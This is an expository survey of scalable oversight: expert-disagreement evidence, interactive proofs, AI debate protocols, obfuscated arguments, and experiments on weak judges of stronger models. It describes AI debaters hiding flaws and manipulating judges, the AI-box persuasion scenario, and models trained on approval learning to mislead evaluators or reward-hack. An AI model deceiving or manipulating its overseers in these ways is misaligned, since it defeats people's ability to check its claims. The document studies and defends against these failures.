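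He offered no test of this claim, but it is plausible for some arguments. Questions make the persuader state hidden premises, and each new answer may contradict an earlier one. But a ban on fabricating evidence still allows omissions and false interpretations, which were all that the entrepreneur and the persuader in the raffle needed. The listener must also notice when they don't understand, whereas Alexander thought he could see that Velikovsky was right.

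### Surprising truths

In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. Many geologists then thought that mountains had formed because the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. People who rejected theories that sounded weird, or who deferred to most geologists, would have rejected continental drift for about half a century. The same policy now keeps people from being persuaded by those who believe the Earth is shrinking. Alexander accepts that the policy leads people to reject some true theories. He thinks that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

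Premise 2 is therefore false. A listener can reasonably reject an argument without finding its flaw, and doesn't need to be as intelligent as the persuader to do so. But this makes the listener better at resisting persuasion, not at judging which claims are true. A listener who rejects all 1,000 of the very strong persuader's claims avoids 810 compelling falsehoods but misses 99 compelling truths, and can't tell the two groups apart by examining the arguments.

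The people who told Yudkowsky they would release an AI once it convinced them it was safe would face the same difficulty. If a dangerous AI could convince them almost as easily as a safe one, they would learn almost nothing from being convinced. They could keep every such AI confined, including the safe ones, or look for evidence that a dangerous AI could not easily produce.

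## How a weaker judge could check a stronger arguer

A listener who can't tell whether an argument is sound by examining it needs other evidence. Philosophers have asked what an outsider can learn about the arguers, and computer scientists have devised ways to question them. If such methods work, a judge could decide well without finding the flaws that a stronger arguer has hidden, and premise 3 of the common argument would matter much less.

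### Two experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert too. A juror who hears two medical witnesses is in this position. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, including their replies to each other
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials
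- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records.

The juror can't tell whether most of a medical argument is true. But he may notice that one witness answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts less trust in quick and fluent replies, because coaching can produce them. If both experts were far more able than the juror, this sign would help him little, because each would always have a reply that sounded good to him.

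The value of agreement depends on how the other experts reached their opinions. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim, and an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The novice should give the claim a probability of 80%. If an equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the probability rises to 94%. If a disciple repeats what the first expert said, it stays at 80%. If the second opinion comes from a colleague who reads the expert's reasons, accepts all the correct conclusions and objects to half of the mistaken ones, the colleague's agreement raises the probability to 89%.

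Goldman argues that a second opinion adds nothing if its holder was just as likely to agree with the expert whether the claim was true or false. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, a thousand copies of one AI system would be much more like an expert's disciples than like independent experts.

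Credentials have a similar weakness, because they mostly show that a candidate satisfied earlier experts. If the two arguers know far more than anyone else, nobody is qualified to certify them.

Evidence of bias is more useful, since a novice can often find out who is paying an expert without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps only if the novice can find out what the experts want, which is harder with an AI.

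Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001 hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that someone has made many correct predictions without knowing how they did it, however large the capability gap. But this works only for questions whose answers eventually become obvious, and an adviser with a perfect record could still be planning to lie when it matters. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and questions whether assessing the experts will reliably give novices a better justified view than they started with.

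### Questions the judge can mark

A judge can sometimes do better by setting a test. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped.

If the balls differ in colour, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the prover can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

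The judge has now confirmed something he can't see. The test works because he knows the answer to his own question, and the prover can find it out only if the claim is true. Greater intelligence would not help a lying prover, who has nothing to work the answer out from. The test fails if something else gives the answer away, such as a scratch on one ball or the judge's expression, so a prover who is good at reading people might still cheat. It also can't show that the balls are the same colour, because a prover who wanted the judge to believe that could pretend to guess.

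In what computer scientists call an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a verifier can therefore check calculations that might take exponentially long to carry out.

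The theorem also covers the guarantee a short certificate could not give the listener in the raffle. If the listener demanded 70% certainty, a powerful enough prover could convince them that no selection of facts would mislead them, even if there were far too many selections to try.

The method translates a claim into algebra and tests the algebra at random points. For example, two different polynomials of degree 100 can have the same value at no more than 100 points. If a prover falsely says that two such polynomials are identical, a judge who picks one whole number at random from a million will find a difference at least 99.99% of the time. The prover must commit to the claim before learning which number the judge will pick.

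This method requires a precise formula to test, and nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair or a plan is wise. Human judgement is a "black box", in that it gives answers without revealing how it reaches them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false for calculations that consult a black box.

A listener can still use the general idea. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper on conversations between people and language models, the person accepts a claim only because it has passed checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one in four and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks about once in 1,000 times, however well the model argued for it.

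### Setting one arguer against another

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having AI systems debate before a human judge. Two equally able systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most useful true information, and that system wins while the other loses. Each system chooses its own answer, so both may give the same one. Developers would train the systems by having them play many such debates against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go.

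In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of these points or compare every possible destination. If Alice named a poor destination, Bob could win by naming a better one, so her best strategy is to start with the best one she knows.

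Debate can also deal with questions too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many there are below 500,000, and the judge subtracts to get Alice's count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that range in half again, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. For numbers below a billion, the debate would need only about ten more rounds.

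Irving and colleagues' central hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs have the same limit, but in a debate the judge only has to decide the last small step, so a human opinion can replace a formula.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move, but real systems will miss some. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) also objects that Irving and colleagues mention the competitive game between the debaters without properly formalising or analysing it.

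The two arguers also have to be evenly matched, though both can be more capable than the judge. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Developers can avoid this by using two copies of the same system.

The judge also has to be right about the final step, though this doesn't always require understanding the subject. If both debaters accept some statements about "functors" and disagree only about whether another follows from them, a judge with basic logic may be able to decide without knowing what a functor is. But Irving and colleagues worry that people often judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Even a judge who is right about 999 steps out of 1,000 can be misled, because a dishonest debater who knows the exception can steer the debate towards it.

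A debater might also try to manipulate the judge instead of answering the question. Irving and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's AI-box game, but think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge. They suggest keeping statements short so that the other debater has time to warn the judge.

They tried a simple version in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit, and the judge, another program, could see only six of its pixels. The honest side won 89% of the debates when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, but only 74% when the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit. Making debaters commit to a story early helps the judge for the same reason it helps in court.

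### Whether argument favours the truth

Scott Alexander made a related claim in 2017, when he called reasoned argument an *asymmetric weapon*, one that works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it helps whoever is stronger, whether or not they are right. A moving documentary is also symmetric, since it can support either side.

A technique is asymmetric if it raises the share of sound arguments accepted (*h*) by more than the share of unsound ones accepted (*f*). A persuader can test a technique by asking whether it would help just as much with an invalid point. A confident tone would, but setting out each step clearly would help it less, because a bad step becomes easier to notice. A vivid example could illustrate the main point or distract from it.

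Even a small advantage for the truth could be enough if a judge can use it repeatedly. If the honest side wins 60% of debates, a judge who holds 101 independent debates on the same question and goes with the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But debates before the same judge aren't independent. If the judge has a false belief that the liar can exploit, it will affect all 101 debates, and repetition will only make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

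A conversation with one well-informed party doesn't seem to favor truth much over falsehood, given how poorly the AI persuaders' listeners told true claims from false ones. In a debate, the judge also hears from an opponent who knows enough to spot a false claim and has a reason to point it out.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat, and could fix most of them. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the debater were an AI, the opponent could question a copy saved at that earlier point. But they found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*,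 which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and neither side knows where the mistake is.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, as Lucas's method did for 2⁶⁷ − 1, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and says that there are none in either. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably tell which. If he could, he could keep dividing the range until he found a factor, which is far too difficult. In the debate about counting primes, he could always pick a half with a wrong count, because he had enough computing power to know the right counts.

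A general recipe shows how easily someone can construct such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

If *A* is false, statement 1 is wrong. If *A* is true, statement 2 is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one of them is wrong, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Alice can defend each statement in the same way, using new statements that nobody is sure about. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

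Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either. To hide it, she only has to keep building on things that neither side can determine, whereas Premise 3 was that a persuader hides a flaw by being clever enough to put it where the listener won't look. So a listener as intelligent as the persuader, or somewhat more so, may still be unable to refute the argument. Bob can resist it because he has tested the number and knows the conclusion is false, but that doesn't help the judge, who has to decide whether to believe him.

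The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out some honest arguments about physics that had around 30 parts with less than half of each argument written down. At the most detailed level, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether something was practically certain or 96% likely. Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say it is reliable and another say it must contain a mistake somewhere.

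The evidence that this happens often is limited. In the RSA example, Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is notoriously difficult, so his failure to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano say that their physics arguments had no such giveaway. But according to a reply below their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in those arguments.

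Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would be enough. Random checks are enough when an argument can't go wrong without many mistakes. If at least a fifth of the steps in any false version were wrong, 20 random checks would find a mistake about 99% of the time.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*. In its simplest version, the arguer, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning, her opponent, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is lying, Bob can find the mistake by going through the steps himself, which takes little more work than solving the problem honestly. The honest side can win even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

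The RSA trick fails under these rules because Alice can no longer break a claim into parts and leave Bob to find the bad one. To claim that a range contains no factors, she would have to write out a check of every candidate in it, which would take far too long.

Suppose an AI has drafted a very long contract and explained why each clause is there. A person could read it all, but under this procedure would only need to read the passage Bob disputes. The method saves the judge a lot of work on arguments that people could check with enough time. It doesn't help if the reasoning is too long for the AI to write out, or if the AI knows the answer in a way people couldn't follow.

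Human judgements also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters argue about probabilities. In their example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude those with clear flaws. Alice might say that 75% of people would call a given study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

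If Alice skews each of the 1,000 judgements in a long review by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody will notice any single error, but together the errors might change the conclusion. The method therefore works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in people's judgements, and the number of opinions the judge must collect grows with the square of that sensitivity. For a fixed sensitivity, the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the published version still requires millions of opinions on a disputed step, even if the probability of the conclusion never changes by more than people's judgements do.

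The proof also assumes that the disputed step gets a reliable answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, as any real judge seems likely to be.

### Making the arguer dispute the doubts

Writing out a whole argument can take a lot of computation, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

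Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and adds that he expects one of them to be false, so he rejects the conclusion. In a simplified version of the scoring, Alice wins the difference between an estimate and the truth if she is right about the direction of the error, and loses it if she is wrong. If she says that one of the estimates is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains

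0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten steps are true and Alice knows it, she wins 0.1 every time. So she can profit from disputing Bob's doubts only if she knows something he has got wrong. She lacks that knowledge when the argument is obfuscated, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

Bob could abuse this rule. If a true conclusion depends on 1,000 steps that must all be right, he can reject it by giving each step a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Alice could then win only 0.001 by disputing any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend too much on small doubts about their parts. They measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

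For the chain of 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. If two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most do. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to reject a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. He would need to give the favourable studies an average 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice could win a useful amount by disputing that estimate.

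Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to each part of it. They also prove that Bob can defeat false arguments on average, even unstable ones, without much more computing power than Alice. But Alice may lose when she has only unstable arguments for a true claim. In the example of the 100 arguments at the start, this means the judge accepts fewer false conclusions but also rejects some true ones.

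"Not too much greater" also covers a wide range. The proof's allowance for Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2³*^q*, where *q* is the number of parts at each level. With ten parts, that is about a billion. The honest side's guaranteed margin also shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels of splitting, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, compared with up to 1 for a correct challenge in the last round. These are worst-case bounds, and real debates might do much better, but the bounds make it hard to say whether the method would be practical.

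As with Wojtowicz's theorem, an earlier version contained a mistake, an incorrect definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### Checking a single arguer again

Several papers in 2026 examined whether the judge needs a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents procedures with a single AI for calculations that consult human judgement, a case Shamir's theorem doesn't cover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if the honest opponent in a debate needs only modest computing power, one can turn the debate into a procedure with a single arguer and the same guarantees. This suggests that the judge's protection in such debates comes from the checking, which can be done without a rival.

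In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the judge saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one, which couldn't be done with a human witness. The AI can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method's guarantee depends on the answer being robust to some errors, a requirement much like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. The experiment used only 50 images, which the researchers chose because they met this requirement. The researchers also acknowledge that in their simple test, the judge could have estimated the answers without the AI by looking at about as many samples.

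*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a new debate protocol that aims to use as little effort as each problem allows. It also notes that developers have already trained AI on mathematics with a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### Questions without checkable steps

All these methods require the judge to be able to tell right from wrong at some point. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognise a disease correctly but struggle to explain how. Debate is much better suited to testing reasoning than to testing knowledge that comes from recognising patterns.

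Patients eventually get better or worse, so a novice can check the doctor's track record. Moral philosophy has no such record, because no future event will show which theory of ethics was right, the way an eclipse can test an astronomer's prediction. Splitting a moral argument into small steps may only lead to a moral intuition the judge already holds, and that intuition may be what is in dispute. Irving and colleagues raise this worry and ask whether a debate could talk people out of moral views that were wrong to begin with.

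A developer might try to improve an AI's moral philosophy by rewarding it for arguments that professional philosophers rate highly. Suppose it writes 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, and the philosophers approve 80 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones. If the AI learned to write only sound arguments of the same quality, it would get 160 approvals out of 200. If it still wrote 100 of each but made the unsound ones so persuasive that the philosophers approved them all, it would get 180. The AI would then earn more reward for making its unsound arguments more persuasive than for replacing them with sound ones, and the philosophers would approve a larger share of the unsound arguments than of the sound ones.

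Formal proof can help with part of the problem. An AI could prove that several attractive moral principles contradict one another, and anyone could check the proof, just as Frege could check Russell's. But the proof would not show which principle to give up.

Developers could also train an AI on questions with known answers and penalise it whenever it convinced a judge of something false. They would have to hope that this also made the AI less persuasive when it argued for falsehoods in ethics, where nobody could check the answers. The AI might instead learn to recognise questions with known answers and be careful only with those.

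## Experiments with weak judges and strong arguers

Debate is meant to work around premise 3, that finding a flaw takes at least as much intelligence as hiding it. An opponent as able as the arguer finds the flaw, and the judge only has to recognise it once the opponent points it out. The proofs assume that judges can do this, and since 2022 researchers have been testing whether real judges can.

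Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single arguer defends one answer. In the usual version, the researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong about half the time.

A judge can be weaker than the arguers by having less information or by reasoning less well. If a juror has never seen a contract, a debater can supply the missing information by quoting the relevant clause. But a quotation won't help a juror who has read the contract and can't work out what it implies. Premise 3 is about intelligence, so experiments in which the judge only lacks information don't test it very well.

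### Hiding the text from the judge

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed people one- or two-turn debates about such questions without giving them full access to the text. The debates did not make people's answers more accurate.

Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. People who could read the text argued before judges who could not, and the judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were tuned to be more persuasive, apparently because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

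Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also see the text. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding the right quotation, since an honest debater can often quote a sentence that settles the question, which a liar usually can't do.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) then tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. The gain from debate depended on the kind of task. When the arguers had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the weak judge answer alone.

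### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In consultancies, one copy argued for an assigned side. The models had reference sources to cite and the judges could question them, so the judges' main disadvantage was a lack of information.

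| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be chance. The lead was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up about 60% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

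The detailed results also show how well people judge a single arguer. They sided with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. By the formula for correct verdicts given at the start, that makes

50 + 50 × (0.84 − 0.63) ≈ 60 out of 100,

which is about what Rahman and colleagues observed. The judges did favour the truth, but not by much.

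Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The researchers scored confidence by the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

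### Judges who know little about the subject

The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had no hidden text to quote. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about and wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

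Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. They knew far more about the topics than the judges and may also have reasoned better, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning ability.

The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

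This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so anything that merely unsettled people's beliefs would have raised its score. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, which would not be surprising if they had all guessed. But another group, which read debates before its members discussed the question with one another, went from 52% to 63%. After reading a debate, about 61% of the two groups combined were right, which is clearly better than guessing.

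The discussion that followed did not improve accuracy further (62%). Voting worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

AI judges gained much less. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% afterwards, though that drop could be chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. These models were weaker than the debaters on general tests but knew the topics well, so they are a poor stand-in for a judge who knows little about the topic.

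The small model Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, about what it would have got by guessing. Reading two competent arguments seems to have made it miss questions it could otherwise have answered. In the legal experiments described earlier, another small model also couldn't tell which of two arguments was better.

The AI judges also did not reliably help one another. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, those in the minority moved towards the truth more often than away from it. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found that a strong model has less influence on a group's vote when it speaks after two weaker ones, and that the group is then less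 accurate.

### Judges who reason less well

Elasky and colleagues provide the best test of reasoning ability because their judge sees everything. One model answers a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A second copy of the model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison procedure, the first model defends its answer without a critic.

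The researchers gave the judge one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones, and averaged the two. The first score combines the share of approved answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were approved, and the second does the same for rejected and incorrect answers. They used this measure because counting correct verdicts would make a judge who approved everything look good whenever most answers were right. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 60% of the time but scores 37.5 out of 100.

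| Task | Arguer (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
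| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The small differences in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet with a critic's help it judged answers about as well as the critic did. This counts strongly against premise 3 as a general rule. If the critic points to something easy to check, a judge can recognise a flaw it couldn't have found itself, even in an answer to a problem it couldn't solve. On a programming problem, the critic might point to an input for which the program gives the wrong output. The judge then only has to work through that one case, just as anyone could check the three small groups that exposed the mistake in Wojtowicz's proof.

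Elasky and colleagues think a judge gains from a critic only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The gains do not follow the size of the gap between arguer and judge. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence also made the judge less careful. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With one, the share fell to between 16% and 31%, and it began to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

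Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts in the three pairings that benefited. This does not quite fit the theory of debate, in which the exchange gradually narrows a dispute to one small step, but these problems may have been too short to need narrowing.

With only five pairings, the explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. The experiment also didn't test deliberate deception. The first model defended its own answer and the critic could give its own assessment, so the flaws were unintentional. A persuader that deliberately hid a flaw might have made it harder to find or to demonstrate with a single case.

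### Letting the arguers settle their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether weak judges would do better if the arguers cooperated. They used 620 expert-level questions, drawn from three sets, on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw the questions in full but lacked the knowledge or reasoning ability to answer most of them.

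In the debates, each strong model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the two models looked for the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could change its answer. In *double consultancy*, each explained its answer separately, without replying to the other.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
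| Judge after double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Tossing a coin between the two models' answers | 50% |
| Always believing the better of the two models | 64.6% |

The last two rows follow from how the researchers chose the questions, and they change how the first two should be read. The judge's accuracy rose from 20% to 49% with debate, but a judge who has read a debate knows which two answers the strong models favour, and choosing between those at random would do just as well. On average, the arguments themselves didn't help these judges. Double consultancy worked better than debate, perhaps because the model with the wrong answer had no chance to attack the right one.

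Disagreement resolution did best of the three procedures, but its result depends almost entirely on how often the strong models persuade each other of the correct answer. They reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases.

With one pair of strong models, the researchers also compared judges of different ability. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. This makes sense if the stronger judges could learn from disputes that the weakest could not follow. A judge who can't follow a dispute does better to let the models settle it, provided that they are trying to answer correctly, as Jiang and colleagues assume. Two deceptive models could agree on a false answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept it.

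### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a judge's success depends on the size of the gap between judge and debater. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to other models', and separate ratings as a debater and as a judge.

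In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not more successful debaters. The researchers found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, and almost no change for either role on a fourth. (Where a question was about an article, the judge could not read it, so part of the gap was missing information.)

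On this evidence, a judge's chances of reaching the right answer depend on the judge's own ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. Engels and colleagues say this is expected when two sides oppose each other. If both debaters become more able, one gets better at hiding flaws and the other at exposing them. The judge must still be able to recognise a flaw once it is exposed, but may not need to improve each time the debaters do.

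A weak judge still does poorly when the gap is large. The researchers estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated this figure from lines fitted to the ratings rather than observing it directly, and they assumed that developers would use the best number of intermediate judges to bridge the gap. The lines are also weak evidence about debaters much stronger than the ones they tested.

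### Training on approval

The arguers in most of these experiments had not practised on the judge, but developers do train language models on people's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

This is risky if people approve of many wrong answers, as the judges in Rahman's consultancies did. Like the AI that wrote moral philosophy in the earlier example, a model may then earn more reward by making false claims persuasive than by replacing them with true ones.

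Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this concern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that training on human approval made evaluators accept more wrong answers. For this to happen, training only has to find the kinds of mistake evaluators tend to miss, much as the attacking program found KataGo's blind spot by playing it repeatedly. The model needn't be told to deceive anyone or be more intelligent than its evaluators.

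Debate training gives each model an opponent that can point out such mistakes, but it also rewards whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues summarise the few attempts so far. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical problems by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit that judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback, debate training led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

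### Questions without known answers

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions they can already answer. These questions often have decisive evidence that an honest arguer can point to and a weak judge can check, such as a sentence in the text or an input that makes a program fail. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can also help to judge research proposals and long-term plans, where such evidence may not exist, but they did not test this.

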